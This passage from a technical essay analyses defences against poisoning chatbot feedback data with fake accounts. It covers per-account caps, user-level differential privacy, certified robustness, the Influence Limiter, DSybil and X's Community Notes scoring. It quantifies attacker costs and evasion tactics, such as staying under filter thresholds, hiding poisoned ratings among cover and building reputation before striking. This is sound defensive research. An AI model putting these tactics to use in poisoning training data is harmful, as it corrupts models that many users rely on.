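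A company also has to decide what counts as an item, such as a prompt or a comparison. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. At that rate, 200 prompts from one customer could produce between 1,200 and 7,200 comparisons for the reward model.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on users' follow-up messages. When a user asked for a change, the model rewrote its earlier answer, and training taught it to prefer the new version. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers kept only users with at least three conversations, so they could work out what each person liked. They dropped users with more than 100, because those accounts often sent low-quality instructions written by a program.

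The upper limit excludes all of a user's conversations if there are more than 100, rather than keeping 100 of them. This catches a careless attacker who runs everything from one account, but an attacker who knows the rule can stop at 100. The researchers also excluded conversations of more than ten turns, but 100 conversations within that limit could still contain several hundred follow-up messages.

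Limiting how much data heavy users contribute can improve a model even when nobody is attacking it. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users, who contributed a few conversations each, and another on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. The model trained on the larger group did better in tests that simulated how real users would judge its answers.

### What a cap removes

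Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 900 give one rating each, 90 give ten and 10 give 200. That makes 3,800 ratings, and the ten heaviest users supply more than half of them. The table shows the effect of different caps.

| Cap per account | Ratings kept | Largest account's share | Accounts needed to place 200 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,800 | 5.3% | 1 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 2.2% | 4 |
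| 10 | 1,900 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

A cap of ten ratings per account removes half the data, all of it from ten accounts. Lowering the cap to one removes another 900 ratings, mostly from moderately active users.

If each account can contribute at most b items, an attacker with k accounts can still contribute k × b items. The cap forces the attacker to use more accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how much accounts cost. At 10 to 26 cents per phone code, 20 accounts cost between $2 and $5.20. Even with a cap of one item per account, an attacker could contribute 200 items for at most $52.

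Real contributions can be just as uneven. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails in the training set and the most active 5,049. The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. With a limit of two emails per sender, perplexity was 23.0. It fell to 19.9 with a limit of five, but only to 19.5 with ten. On summaries of books, raising the limit from two to twenty per book reduced perplexity by only 0.5. A cap of five or ten may therefore reduce a model's quality only slightly, although predicting emails is a different task from learning what users prefer.

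When a sender had too few emails, Chua and colleagues repeated the ones that sender had. A chatbot company should avoid doing this with ratings, because it would turn one poisoned rating into ten.

The company also has to choose which ratings to keep. If it keeps the first ten or the longest ten, an attacker can make sure the poisoned ones are among them. Choosing at random prevents this, and it means that any honest-looking ratings the attacker adds as cover will displace some of the poisoned ones. If a fake account hides 10 poisoned ratings among 190 honest-looking ones, a random ten will include only 0.5 poisoned ratings on average. The attacker can respond by leaving the cover conversations unrated, but then all the account's ratings concern the same subject, which makes the account easier to spot.

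Choosing at random which of a user's examples to keep need not reduce model quality much. Chua and colleagues compared five ways of choosing ten emails per sender, using a training method that added privacy noise. Random choice gave a perplexity of 35.23, while the five methods ranged from 34.95 (the best, from choosing the longest emails) to 35.28.

### Items with more than one owner

Applying a cap is harder when an item belongs to several people, such as a shared document or a group photo. Keeping it uses up part of each owner's allowance. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, describe an algorithm that keeps at most b records per user and tries to retain as much data as possible. It can process many users at once:

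1. Put all the records in one random order and give every user an allowance of b records.
2. For each user with some allowance left, propose that user's highest-placed available records, up to the remaining allowance.
3. Keep a record only if the algorithm has proposed it for all its owners in the same round, and reduce each owner's allowance by one.
4. When a user's allowance runs out, remove that user's other records, including shared ones.
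5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may each contribute at most one record. Record 1 belongs to Ana and Ben, record 2 to Ben and Chloe, and record 3 to Chloe alone. If the random order is 1, 2, 3, the algorithm proposes record 1 for both Ana and Ben and keeps it. It proposes record 2 for Chloe but not for Ben, who has already used his allowance, so it removes that record. In the next round it keeps record 3, for a total of two records.

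If record 2 comes first in the order, it uses up both Ben's and Chloe's allowances. The algorithm then removes the other two records and ends with only one, so it doesn't always find the largest possible dataset. An earlier method that handled records one at a time came close to the best result but was too slow for very large collections.

Most chatbot ratings have one owner, and for these the algorithm keeps b ratings at random from each account. The algorithm is more useful if the company treats a phone number, payment card or verified person as a second owner, so that accounts sharing one also share its limit. Limits can differ between owners, so a company could set a higher limit for an office phone number than for a private one.

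### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

A cap limits what an account puts into training but not how much the model changes in response. Differential privacy limits that change. Researchers developed it to limit what anyone could learn about one person from a statistic or a trained model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026) describes its guarantee as an outcome that stays roughly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. If one person's data barely affects the model, the model reveals little about that person, and a hostile person can do little to steer it.

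The user-level version treats everything one user contributed as a unit. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one user's data, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is user-level differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The set S could contain, for example, all models that recommend the attacker's product. One user can raise the probability that training produces such a model by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

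One common method limits each user's influence at every training step. The developer picks a random group of users and calculates the average change each user's items would make to the model. If a user's average exceeds a fixed size, the developer shrinks it to that size. The developer then combines the averages and adds enough random noise to hide any one user's contribution.

Capping the number of items per user can also extend differential privacy from single items to whole users. If each user contributes at most b items, the user-level ε is at most b times the item-level ε. For example, with an item-level ε of 0.1 and a cap of ten items, the user-level ε is at most 1.

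The same reasoning shows what happens when an attacker has several accounts. Replacing k users one at a time multiplies the probability by up to e^ε at each step, which gives

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Suppose ε is 1 and training on honest feedback would produce the unwanted behaviour once in 1,000 runs. The limits below leave out the δ term.

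| Hostile accounts | Largest possible factor | Limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 7 | 1,097 | None |

The δ term also grows, to about 86 times δ for five accounts. At ε = 1, the guarantee protects against a handful of hostile accounts but not a Sybil attack. To hold 40 accounts to the same factor of 148, the company would need an ε of 0.125. These figures are worst-case limits, and a real attack may achieve much less.

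### From theory to certified models

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, were the first to show that this guarantee limits poisoning. They described an attack by its cost J, which measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. An attacker who changes k items in a dataset D can't reduce the cost below

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

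where D̃ is the poisoned dataset. This holds when the cost is never negative and δ is zero. To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε items. A tenfold cut therefore takes at least 24 items when ε is 0.1, but only three when ε is 1. Ma and colleagues protected single items, and the same formula applies to users if the training method protects each user's whole contribution.

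They also attacked small statistical models with this protection. In one test, the attacker tried to make a model trained on 310 patients' records classify ten people with abnormal spines as normal. With ε set to 0.1, the attack succeeded by altering at most 100 patients' records. In another test, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacker knew the whole dataset and could rewrite other people's records, which a chatbot user can't do. Even so, the attacks generally had less effect than the formula allows, so either differential privacy protects better than the theory guarantees or a better attack exists.

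Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned the guarantee into a number of hostile users that a prediction can withstand. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on users' own devices. If the model gives its preferred answer an average probability of F_A and its second choice F_B, the prediction can't change as long as the number of hostile users is below

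$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

K is 1.1 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, so the certificate covers one hostile user. Reducing ε to 0.1 would raise that number to ten if the probabilities stayed the same. In practice, a smaller ε requires more noise, which brings the probabilities closer together and eventually lowers K.

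The researchers found the best balance on handwritten digits at an ε of about 0.63. The model distinguished zeros from ones with 97% accuracy, and its certificates covered at most about four hostile users out of 200. To calculate these figures, they averaged the predictions of 1,000 separately trained models, which would be impractical for a large chatbot. The certificates also covered fewer hostile users when data varied more from user to user, as it would on a chatbot.

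*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves on these methods by using the whole curve of ε and δ values that a training method satisfies instead of a single pair. Its certificates also cover attackers who poison the training data and later alter the input to trigger the planted behaviour. Counting added and deleted items separately makes the bounds tighter, which suits Sybil attacks because they add data without deleting anyone else's. The experiments used two standard collections of small images, so they don't show how well the method would work for a chatbot.

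Splitting the data gives a different kind of certificate. Xie and colleagues describe earlier methods that divide a dataset into parts, train a model on each and take a vote among the models. A chatbot company could do this with reward models by assigning each account's feedback to one part. Suppose 80 of 101 reward models score answer A higher and 21 score answer B higher. An attacker has to change 30 votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 30 accounts because each account affects only one model. But each model learns from only about 1% of the feedback, and the phone verification codes for 30 accounts cost less than $8.

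### What the guarantee costs in quality

The noise that hides one user's influence also hides some of what the model should learn. Chua and colleagues measured this effect on the Enron emails and on the book summaries, treating each book as a user. The table gives perplexity after training with the user-averaging method.

| ε | Largest factor for one user | Emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
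| No noise | No limit | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 35.1 | 27.4 |

For the emails, most of the loss in quality already occurs at the weakest guarantee, ε = 8. Perplexity there is 50% higher than without noise, yet one hostile user could in theory still make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The model was small and is now old, but *DP-SelFT* (Chen, 2026) still describes the gap in quality between private and ordinary fine-tuning as "substantial".

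Having more users helps. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple reward model trained on comparisons from n users. The smallest error that privacy must add depends on n times ε, so a company with 100 times as many users could in principle use an ε 100 times smaller for the same added error. The privacy guarantee would then cover 100 times as many hostile accounts. A popular chatbot may have far more people rating its answers than the roughly 18,000 senders in the Enron training set. This makes user-level privacy more promising for a large company than the small experiments suggest, though nobody has shown that the analysis carries over to a full-sized chatbot.

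Zhang and colleagues also explain why randomised response, a simple way of protecting ratings, fails. The developer flips each preference at random with a certain probability. To protect a user who has given several ratings, the developer has to divide ε among them. With an ε of 1, a single rating keeps its true value 73% of the time. With ten ratings per user, each keeps its true value only 52.5% of the time, and with 100, only 50.25%, barely better than a coin toss. The total error therefore grows as users contribute more, and a low cap on ratings per user reduces it.

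Their own method averages each user's contribution, removes outliers and adds less noise when users broadly agree. It did better than other user-level methods at steering sentiment and writing summaries. But Chua and colleagues found that a related method would add less noise than the standard one only if users' contributions were about ten times closer together than they were in the emails and book summaries. Chatbot users with different interests may not agree closely enough either.

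The method has another weakness as a defence against poisoning. Zhang and colleagues treat prompts and answers as public and protect only users' choices between answers. Their guarantee limits the effect of changing those choices, but not the effect of an attack in which the user also writes the prompts, as in the MIT experiment.

A company can use the averaging without the noise, which gives up the mathematical guarantee but loses little or no quality. In the tests without noise, averaging ten emails per sender gave a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 19.5 for training on a fixed set of ten emails per sender. In the weighted loss, averaging sets w_u to one divided by the number of items from user u, so every account has the same total weight.

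In the example with 1,000 users, a cap of ten ratings per account lets 20 fake accounts add 200 ratings to 1,900 honest ones and control 9.5% of the total weight. Averaging reduces their share to 2.0%, because every account then counts equally and most honest users gave only one rating. But averaging also gives a new account with one rating as much weight as a user who has rated answers carefully for years.

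## Making new accounts earn influence: the Influence Limiter and DSybil

A company can instead give a new account almost no weight and raise it as the account's ratings prove right. The weight then depends on the account's reputation, a score computed from its past behaviour. If the system is poorly designed, an attacker can earn reputation with little effort and then use it to cast a few damaging votes. Researchers who study recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like, have designed two algorithms, the Influence Limiter and DSybil, with proven limits on the harm an attacker can do.

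### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami's 2008 paper *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises their work on the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that predicts whether a user, or a group of users who all see the same recommendations, will like an item. Ratings from other accounts arrive one at a time, and each can change the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate.

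The algorithm gives every account an allowance, which is the most harm the account could do with its next rating:

$$\text{allowance} = \frac{c}{n} + \text{past help} - \text{past harm}$$

Here n is the number of Sybils the system should withstand, and c is the most damage they should be able to do in total. If a rating could do more harm than the allowance permits, the system moves the prediction only part of the way. An account's total harm can therefore exceed its total help by at most c/n, so n Sybils can do at most c. The proof doesn't depend on how many raters are honest.

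For example, suppose a prediction of 1 means the user will like an item and 0 means they will dislike it. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the user's eventual rating. Let c be 1 and n be 100, so a new account starts with an allowance of 0.010. Each prediction is 0.5 before the account votes, and the account raises it as far as it can. On the first item it can reach only 0.510, because a dislike would then raise the error from 0.25 to 0.26, the most its allowance permits.

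| Rating | Allowance before | New prediction | User's verdict | Change in allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.010 | 0.510 | Likes it | +0.010 |
| Second | 0.020 | 0.519 | Likes it | +0.019 |
| Third | 0.039 | 0.537 | Dislikes it | −0.039 |

The allowance roughly doubles with each correct rating, and the wrong rating uses it up. Over the three ratings, the account did 0.010 more harm than good, which is exactly c/n. If 100 accounts did the same, their combined net damage would be 1, the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one.

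The rule also gives raters a reason to be honest, because they gain the most influence by making their predictions as accurate as possible.

### What honest raters lose

The Influence Limiter can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a Sybil, so it limits the influence of both. In the example, a newcomer who is always right needs eight correct ratings before one of their votes can move a prediction from 0.5 to 1. If the system had to withstand 10,000 Sybils instead of 100, the newcomer would need 15.

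The delay grows slowly because the allowance keeps doubling. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater, across all their ratings, is at most of order log(n/c). They also proved that, in the worst case, any system with the same protection must discard information of the same order from every honest rater.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If 100 accounts toss coins to rate five items, about three will get all five right and look like experts. The expected number of accounts with a perfect record falls below one only after seven items, or after 14 items if there are 10,000 accounts. Until then, a system that limits lucky guessers must also limit knowledgeable raters. An attacker with unlimited accounts will have some with a perfect record however long the system waits, so a recommender that could withstand such an attacker would have to ignore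 everyone.

### How DSybil decides whom to trust

A year later, Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, described an algorithm that they said "can defend against an unlimited number of sybil identities over time". It recommends items that are simply good or bad, such as news stories or downloads that may be corrupted. Accounts can only vote for an item, not against it. The algorithm keeps a separate set of trust scores for each user it serves, and every other account starts at zero. With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, and a threshold of 1, it serves a user called Alice as follows:

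1. For each item, add up the trust of the accounts that voted for it. If any item reaches 1, recommend one of those items.
2. If no item reaches 1, recommend one at random.
3. If a random item turns out to be good, share 0.5 units of trust among its voters who had none, then double the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If any recommended item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.

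When an item that had already reached the threshold turns out to be good, nobody gains trust. Alice was already getting enough help to find it, so another vote for it added nothing. Without this rule, Sybils could vote for obviously good items until each had enough trust to push a bad item over the threshold by itself.

Step 2 chooses at random because Sybils could exploit a rule that always picked the item with the most trust behind it. They could all vote for one good item, gain as much trust as its honest voters, and then split into small groups. To get a bad item recommended, each group would need only one more member than the number of honest voters on some later good item.

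### The limit on bad recommendations

The expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D log M, even under the best possible attack. M is the largest number of Sybils that vote on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users with Alice's taste whose votes together cover a given share of the good items, such as 60%.

The logarithm arises because the trust of one of these like-minded users doubles each time Alice tries a good random item they voted for. That user may start with a tiny share of the 0.5 units, because the Sybils take the rest, but their trust reaches the threshold after about log M doublings. The Sybils can gain only a limited amount of trust each time a random item is good, and they lose at least half a unit whenever they get a bad item recommended. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a limit of a lower order.

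D depends on how evenly votes are spread across users. The DSybil paper measured it using a year of votes from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. The data covered about 497,000 users, 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. The paper assumed that only 1% of users shared Alice's taste. Fewer than five of those users were still enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a few people voted very often. If everyone had voted equally often, D would have been about 240. Removing the 100 most active voters from the actual data left D at around five.

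### Ten billion Sybil votes on Digg

Yu and colleagues used the Digg data to work out how many bad stories Alice would see if she read 20 stories a day from a set of 100 good and 100 bad ones. A good story had 1,239 honest votes on average, only about 12 of them from people with her taste. If up to 10 billion Sybils could vote on each story, at most about 12% of the stories she read would be bad, or 2.4 a day, compared with 10 a day if she picked at random.

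With up to 1,000 Sybils per story, the figure was below 6%. Ten million times as many Sybils only about doubled it, to 12%, as expected from the logarithm. Alice is also safer if she has used the system before the attack starts, because some honest accounts have already earned trust. One day of prior use lowers the 12% to about 6%, and a month lowers it to 4%.

These percentages are upper limits calculated from a formula, not results measured in an attack on Digg. They also rest on generous assumptions. The researchers had no record of which stories were bad, so they treated all the real ones as good and added imaginary bad ones. They chose the like-minded users at random, although people with similar tastes may vote for many of the same stories and so cover fewer stories overall.

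### Why the two results don't conflict

Resnick and Sami's proof that no useful recommender can withstand unlimited Sybils doesn't contradict DSybil's guarantee, because the two use different counts of Sybils. The proof concerns n, the total number of fake accounts the attacker uses. DSybil puts no limit on that total, but its guarantee depends on M, the number that vote on one item. If M were unlimited, the guarantee would no longer limit bad recommendations.

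DSybil therefore still needs a way to restrict voting. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every account to solve a one-minute computational puzzle each week once an item attracts an extraordinary number of votes, such as a billion. An attacker would then need roughly a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes for one story.

The Influence Limiter guarantees that total damage stays within a fixed c, but the amount of honest information it discards grows logarithmically with the number of Sybils. Under DSybil's guarantee, the damage itself can grow with log M, so users may get more bad recommendations as Sybils are added.

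DSybil also makes assumptions that the Influence Limiter doesn't need. Alice must have the same taste as a few very active honest voters, and a reasonable fraction of the items must be good, so that random choices often succeed. DSybil can start every account at zero because, when Alice tries an item at random, it can reward a vote that had no influence on her choice. In the Influence Limiter, an account with no allowance never changes a prediction, so it can never show that it helped.

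### Why reputation needs a starting point

Both algorithms score accounts by what one particular user later thought, so neither produces a single ranking for all users. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows why it matters to start from a particular user. In a network where accounts vouch for one another, a reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, with no account singled out. The paper proves that no symmetric function can be Sybil-proof.

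An attacker can defeat such a function by creating a fake account for every real one and linking the fakes in the same way. The copy of the most trusted account then has the same reputation as the original, because a symmetric function cannot distinguish them. According to *Network Economics*, a set of university lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), an attack can work even if the attacker can add only one account. PageRank, Google's well-known method for ranking web pages, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

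Functions that measure trust outwards from a chosen account can resist fake accounts better. One treats trust as a flow through the network, so an attacker can't increase the total trust reaching their accounts by splitting one account into several. The attacker may still change who ranks above whom, though Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, that prevents this too. Defences based on friendship links usually start from trusted accounts for the same reason. A chatbot company weighting its users by reputation must also decide whose judgement to start from.

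### Why newcomers pay for free accounts

Starting newcomers with little or no influence is unfair to the honest ones. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community could avoid this unfairness. In their model, random pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

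When players can't change their names, the others can punish a cheater in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. When players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer with a clean record. The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept it. A cheater who starts again under a new name then loses more as a newcomer than they gained by cheating.

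These dues make everyone worse off on average. If a fraction α of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average gain per round falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

If 10% of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would still leave them under suspicion nearly all the time, because in a large group somebody slips up in almost every round.

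An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich attacker may also keep out poor, honest users. Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once, which proof-of-personhood systems now try to provide.

A chatbot company using this approach would ignore a new user's ratings until that user had earned influence. Most people would never notice, so the burden on them is small. The effect on the model is larger, because it would learn less from people who rate only occasionally. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, 900 gave only one rating each, so a rule that required eight correct ratings would exclude all 900.

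Yu and colleagues show that the limit on bad recommendations depends far more on how many votes each honest user casts than on how many honest users there are. If each casts ten times as many votes, D falls to about a tenth, and so does the limit. Having ten times as many honest users, each voting as much as before, shrinks the logarithm only slightly. DSybil is therefore a poor fit for a chatbot with millions of users who each leave a few ratings.

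### Protection from a user's own history

A different approach gives accounts no reputation at all and relies on the history of the person receiving the recommendations. Yan and Van Roy, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that for one class of algorithms

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

In this formula, r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators, and n is the number of products the user has already rated. Distortion is how far the manipulated data moves the predictions, averaged over those n products and measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

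Algorithms in this class, which the researchers call linear, in effect mix two forecasts, one learned from honest data and one from manipulated data. Each rating from the user shows which forecast fits better, so the manipulated one gradually loses weight. In the researchers' example, the system predicts 80% of likes and dislikes correctly without manipulation. If manipulators supply 10% of the data, the system can still guarantee 75% accuracy by waiting until a user has rated 21 products. If they supply half, the same guarantee requires 139 ratings.

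The formula doesn't apply to nearest-neighbour algorithms, which find people with similar histories and copy their opinions. Sybils can imitate a user's history and stay among the neighbours even after their votes have misled that user. When Yan and Van Roy added manipulated ratings to a public set of Netflix ratings, the distortion in a nearest-neighbour algorithm was far above the formula's limit, while the distortion in the two robust algorithms they tested stayed within it.

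The guarantee covers the average product, which is a serious weakness against an attacker who targets only one. In the example with 10% manipulated data, the formula would still allow accuracy on a single product to fall by 23 percentage points if all the distortion were concentrated there. It is also unclear whether the guarantee applies to a reward model, since nobody has shown that a large neural network behaves like a linear algorithm. A chatbot that adapted to each user's own ratings might gain some of the protection, but a model shared by all users has no single user's history to rely on.

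### Accounts that behave well and then strike

The obvious way to attack a reputation system is to build up trust and then abuse it. A trial period does little to stop this. If an account must vote for ten good items before its votes count, a Sybil can vote for ten safe ones and then cheat. Yu and colleagues point out that those ten votes don't help anyone either, because the system ignores them.

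Under the Influence Limiter, an attacker has to improve predictions to gain more influence. The account in the table had to improve two predictions before it could do 0.039 units of harm on the third, and its net damage was no greater than if it had attacked at once with its starting allowance. But the improvements may be worth less than they appear, because the system credits whoever moves a prediction first. An attacker who spots an item that will obviously be popular can vote early and take credit for a correction that honest users would soon have made anyway. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to rewarding early votes, and it means the real net damage can exceed c/n.

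Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the current prediction. An attacker who understands the algorithm could submit a rating that does little harm by itself but causes the system to misinterpret later ratings.

DSybil ignores the order of votes, which removes the advantage of voting early. Yu and colleagues tried several attacks on their software. In one, Sybils voted for good stories for several days and then promoted bad ones. Five good days followed by one bad day did the most damage, but Alice still read fewer bad stories than the calculated limit.

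DSybil is still vulnerable to an attack called choking. Sybils that have earned some trust can push good items over the threshold, which prevents the honest voters for those items from gaining trust. The D log M limit already accounts for this, so choking slows the defence but can't break it.

Attackers can also buy an account that someone else has used honestly. In the Influence Limiter, the seller's past help then offsets the buyer's harm. The mathematical limit still holds over the account's whole life, but users who joined after the sale are exposed to the harm without having benefited from the earlier help. A company could reduce this risk by letting reputation fade over time, or by cutting it when an account suddenly moves to a new device and country, but honest users who travel or take a break would lose influence too.

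### Finding out who was right about a chatbot's answer

Both algorithms depend on evidence that arrives after the vote. On Digg, many people vote on the same story, and the user who receives it as a recommendation eventually reads it. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so there may be no second opinion on it. X's Community Notes can compare a person's rating with the eventual verdict on a shared note, but a chatbot company would have to create such evidence itself.

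The company could ask trusted raters to judge a sample of the answers users have rated. If they checked a random 1% of ratings, an honest user would have to submit about 800 on average before they had checked eight. Checking every account's first eight ratings would be quicker for users, but a million accounts would require 8 million judgements. A company that could afford that many might do better to train on them directly, much as Meta's character team now takes its main reward from trained annotators.

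Known-answer items are cheaper. The company shows users two answers and checks whether they choose the one it already knows is better. It can reuse each item with many users. But a language model can pass most of these tests, just as Westwood's survey program passed 99.8% of its attention checks. Eight sessions at 4 cents each, the price of the cheaper survey agents, would add about 32 cents to the cost of an account. That at least doubles the 10 to 26 cents for a phone code, but an attacker who needs only 40 accounts would pay less than $13 extra.

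Subjects that nobody checks are a bigger problem. An attacker could build a reputation on recipes and mathematics, then give poisoned feedback about an obscure product. If no trusted rater checks that product, the account loses none of its allowance and can repeat the attack. The company could keep a separate reputation for each subject, so good judgement about recipes would earn no influence over product advice. It would then need evidence on every subject, including those where it has the least.

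Evidence that arrives late can also let an account exceed its limit. The Influence Limiter assumes that the system learns the result of one rating before it weights the next, but a chatbot company may collect ratings for weeks before it trains. An account with an allowance of 0.039 could submit 100 ratings in that time and do up to 3.9 units of harm, 100 times the intended limit. The company can prevent this by deducting each rating's possible harm from the account's allowance when the user submits it, then restoring that amount once a check shows the rating was right.

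Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, proposes a similar method for researchers who assess one another's papers. An assessor stakes some reputation and gets it back only if later evidence supports the assessment. In Prost's simulations, the system rarely settled criticism of a paper because the necessary evidence was seldom available. A chatbot company that used this method would probably tie up many honest users' allowances for the same reason.

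Even a timely and accurate check measures only the rated answer. In the MIT attack, the harm appeared in answers that nobody had rated. To measure that harm, the company would have to train the model with and without each account's feedback, which is far too expensive to do for every user.

People can also disagree because their tastes differ, without anyone being wrong. DSybil handles this by keeping separate trust scores for each user it serves, but a chatbot company usually trains one model for everybody. If the company measures reputation by agreement with its trusted raters, users who prefer shorter answers or hold minority views will lose influence along with the Sybils. Earned influence is therefore easier to justify for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether code is secure, than for questions of tone or politics.

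## Community Notes: account age, phone checks and earned rating power

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses earned influence to handle political questions every day. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes its scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can work out how many hostile raters it would take to change a result.

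### Who can rate and write notes

To rate notes, a volunteer needs an account at least six months old, a phone number from a carrier X trusts, and no recent violations of the site's rules. Twitter, as X was then called, listed these conditions in 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same age and phone checks, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) confirms that contributors still need a clean record. X admits new contributors every week "in a fair and randomized process", an X representative testified (openparliament.ca). An attacker who applies with 40 accounts therefore can't choose when each one gets in.

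Meta runs a similar system with the same core algorithm. According to its *Community notes* page, Meta also requires an account to be six months old, but it accepts two-factor authentication in place of a phone number. This check may be cheaper to pass, because some kinds of two-factor authentication need only a free app.

New contributors can rate notes but can't write them. They start with a Rating Impact score of zero, gain points by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes, and may write once they reach five. Contributors whose notes are repeatedly judged unhelpful lose points and can temporarily lose the right to write. Twitter first applied this rule to newcomers, then extended it to everyone because, according to a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, it had "increased average note quality so much".

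A separate score determines whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where t is the number of valid ratings a person has made and s is how many of them matched the note's final verdict. The penalty h counts the notes the person called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a verdict, so nobody can build a good record by copying known results.

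X scores notes in two rounds, and the second includes only people with at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.8 and qualifies. If that person has rated one abusive note helpful, the score falls to 0.47, and X ignores all their ratings in the second round.

This rule sets w_u in the weighted loss to either zero or one. An account with ten safe ratings can therefore have as much weight as one with thousands, whereas the Influence Limiter raises an account's influence gradually. The rule also measures accuracy against verdicts that the raters themselves produce, so a large enough group of attackers can change the standard by which X judges them.

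### How the score accounts for viewpoint

Raters can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's core model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The viewpoint scores f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line, which in practice mostly matches the political left-right spectrum. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side. The model estimates all viewpoint scores from the pattern of ratings, and X doesn't ask people about their politics.

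X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. The model estimates how much of a note's support comes from its quality and how much from shared viewpoint. It uses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n, so the model attributes support to viewpoint when the ratings allow it.

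Suppose everyone who rates a note calls it helpful and is of average generosity. Both μ and i_u are about 0.17, which leaves 0.66 for the other two terms to explain. With X's penalties and an average of about 60 ratings per note, the model chooses i_n and f_n to minimise

$$\sum_{u} (0.66 - i_n - f_u f_n)^2 + 9\,i_n^2 + 1.8\,f_n^2$$

The table compares 100 like-minded raters with 20 of mixed views, holding the raters' own scores fixed.

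| Raters who called the note helpful | Note's helpfulness, i_n | Note's viewpoint, f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all at +0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | Not shown |
| 20, half at +0.5 and half at −0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | Shown if it passes the other checks |

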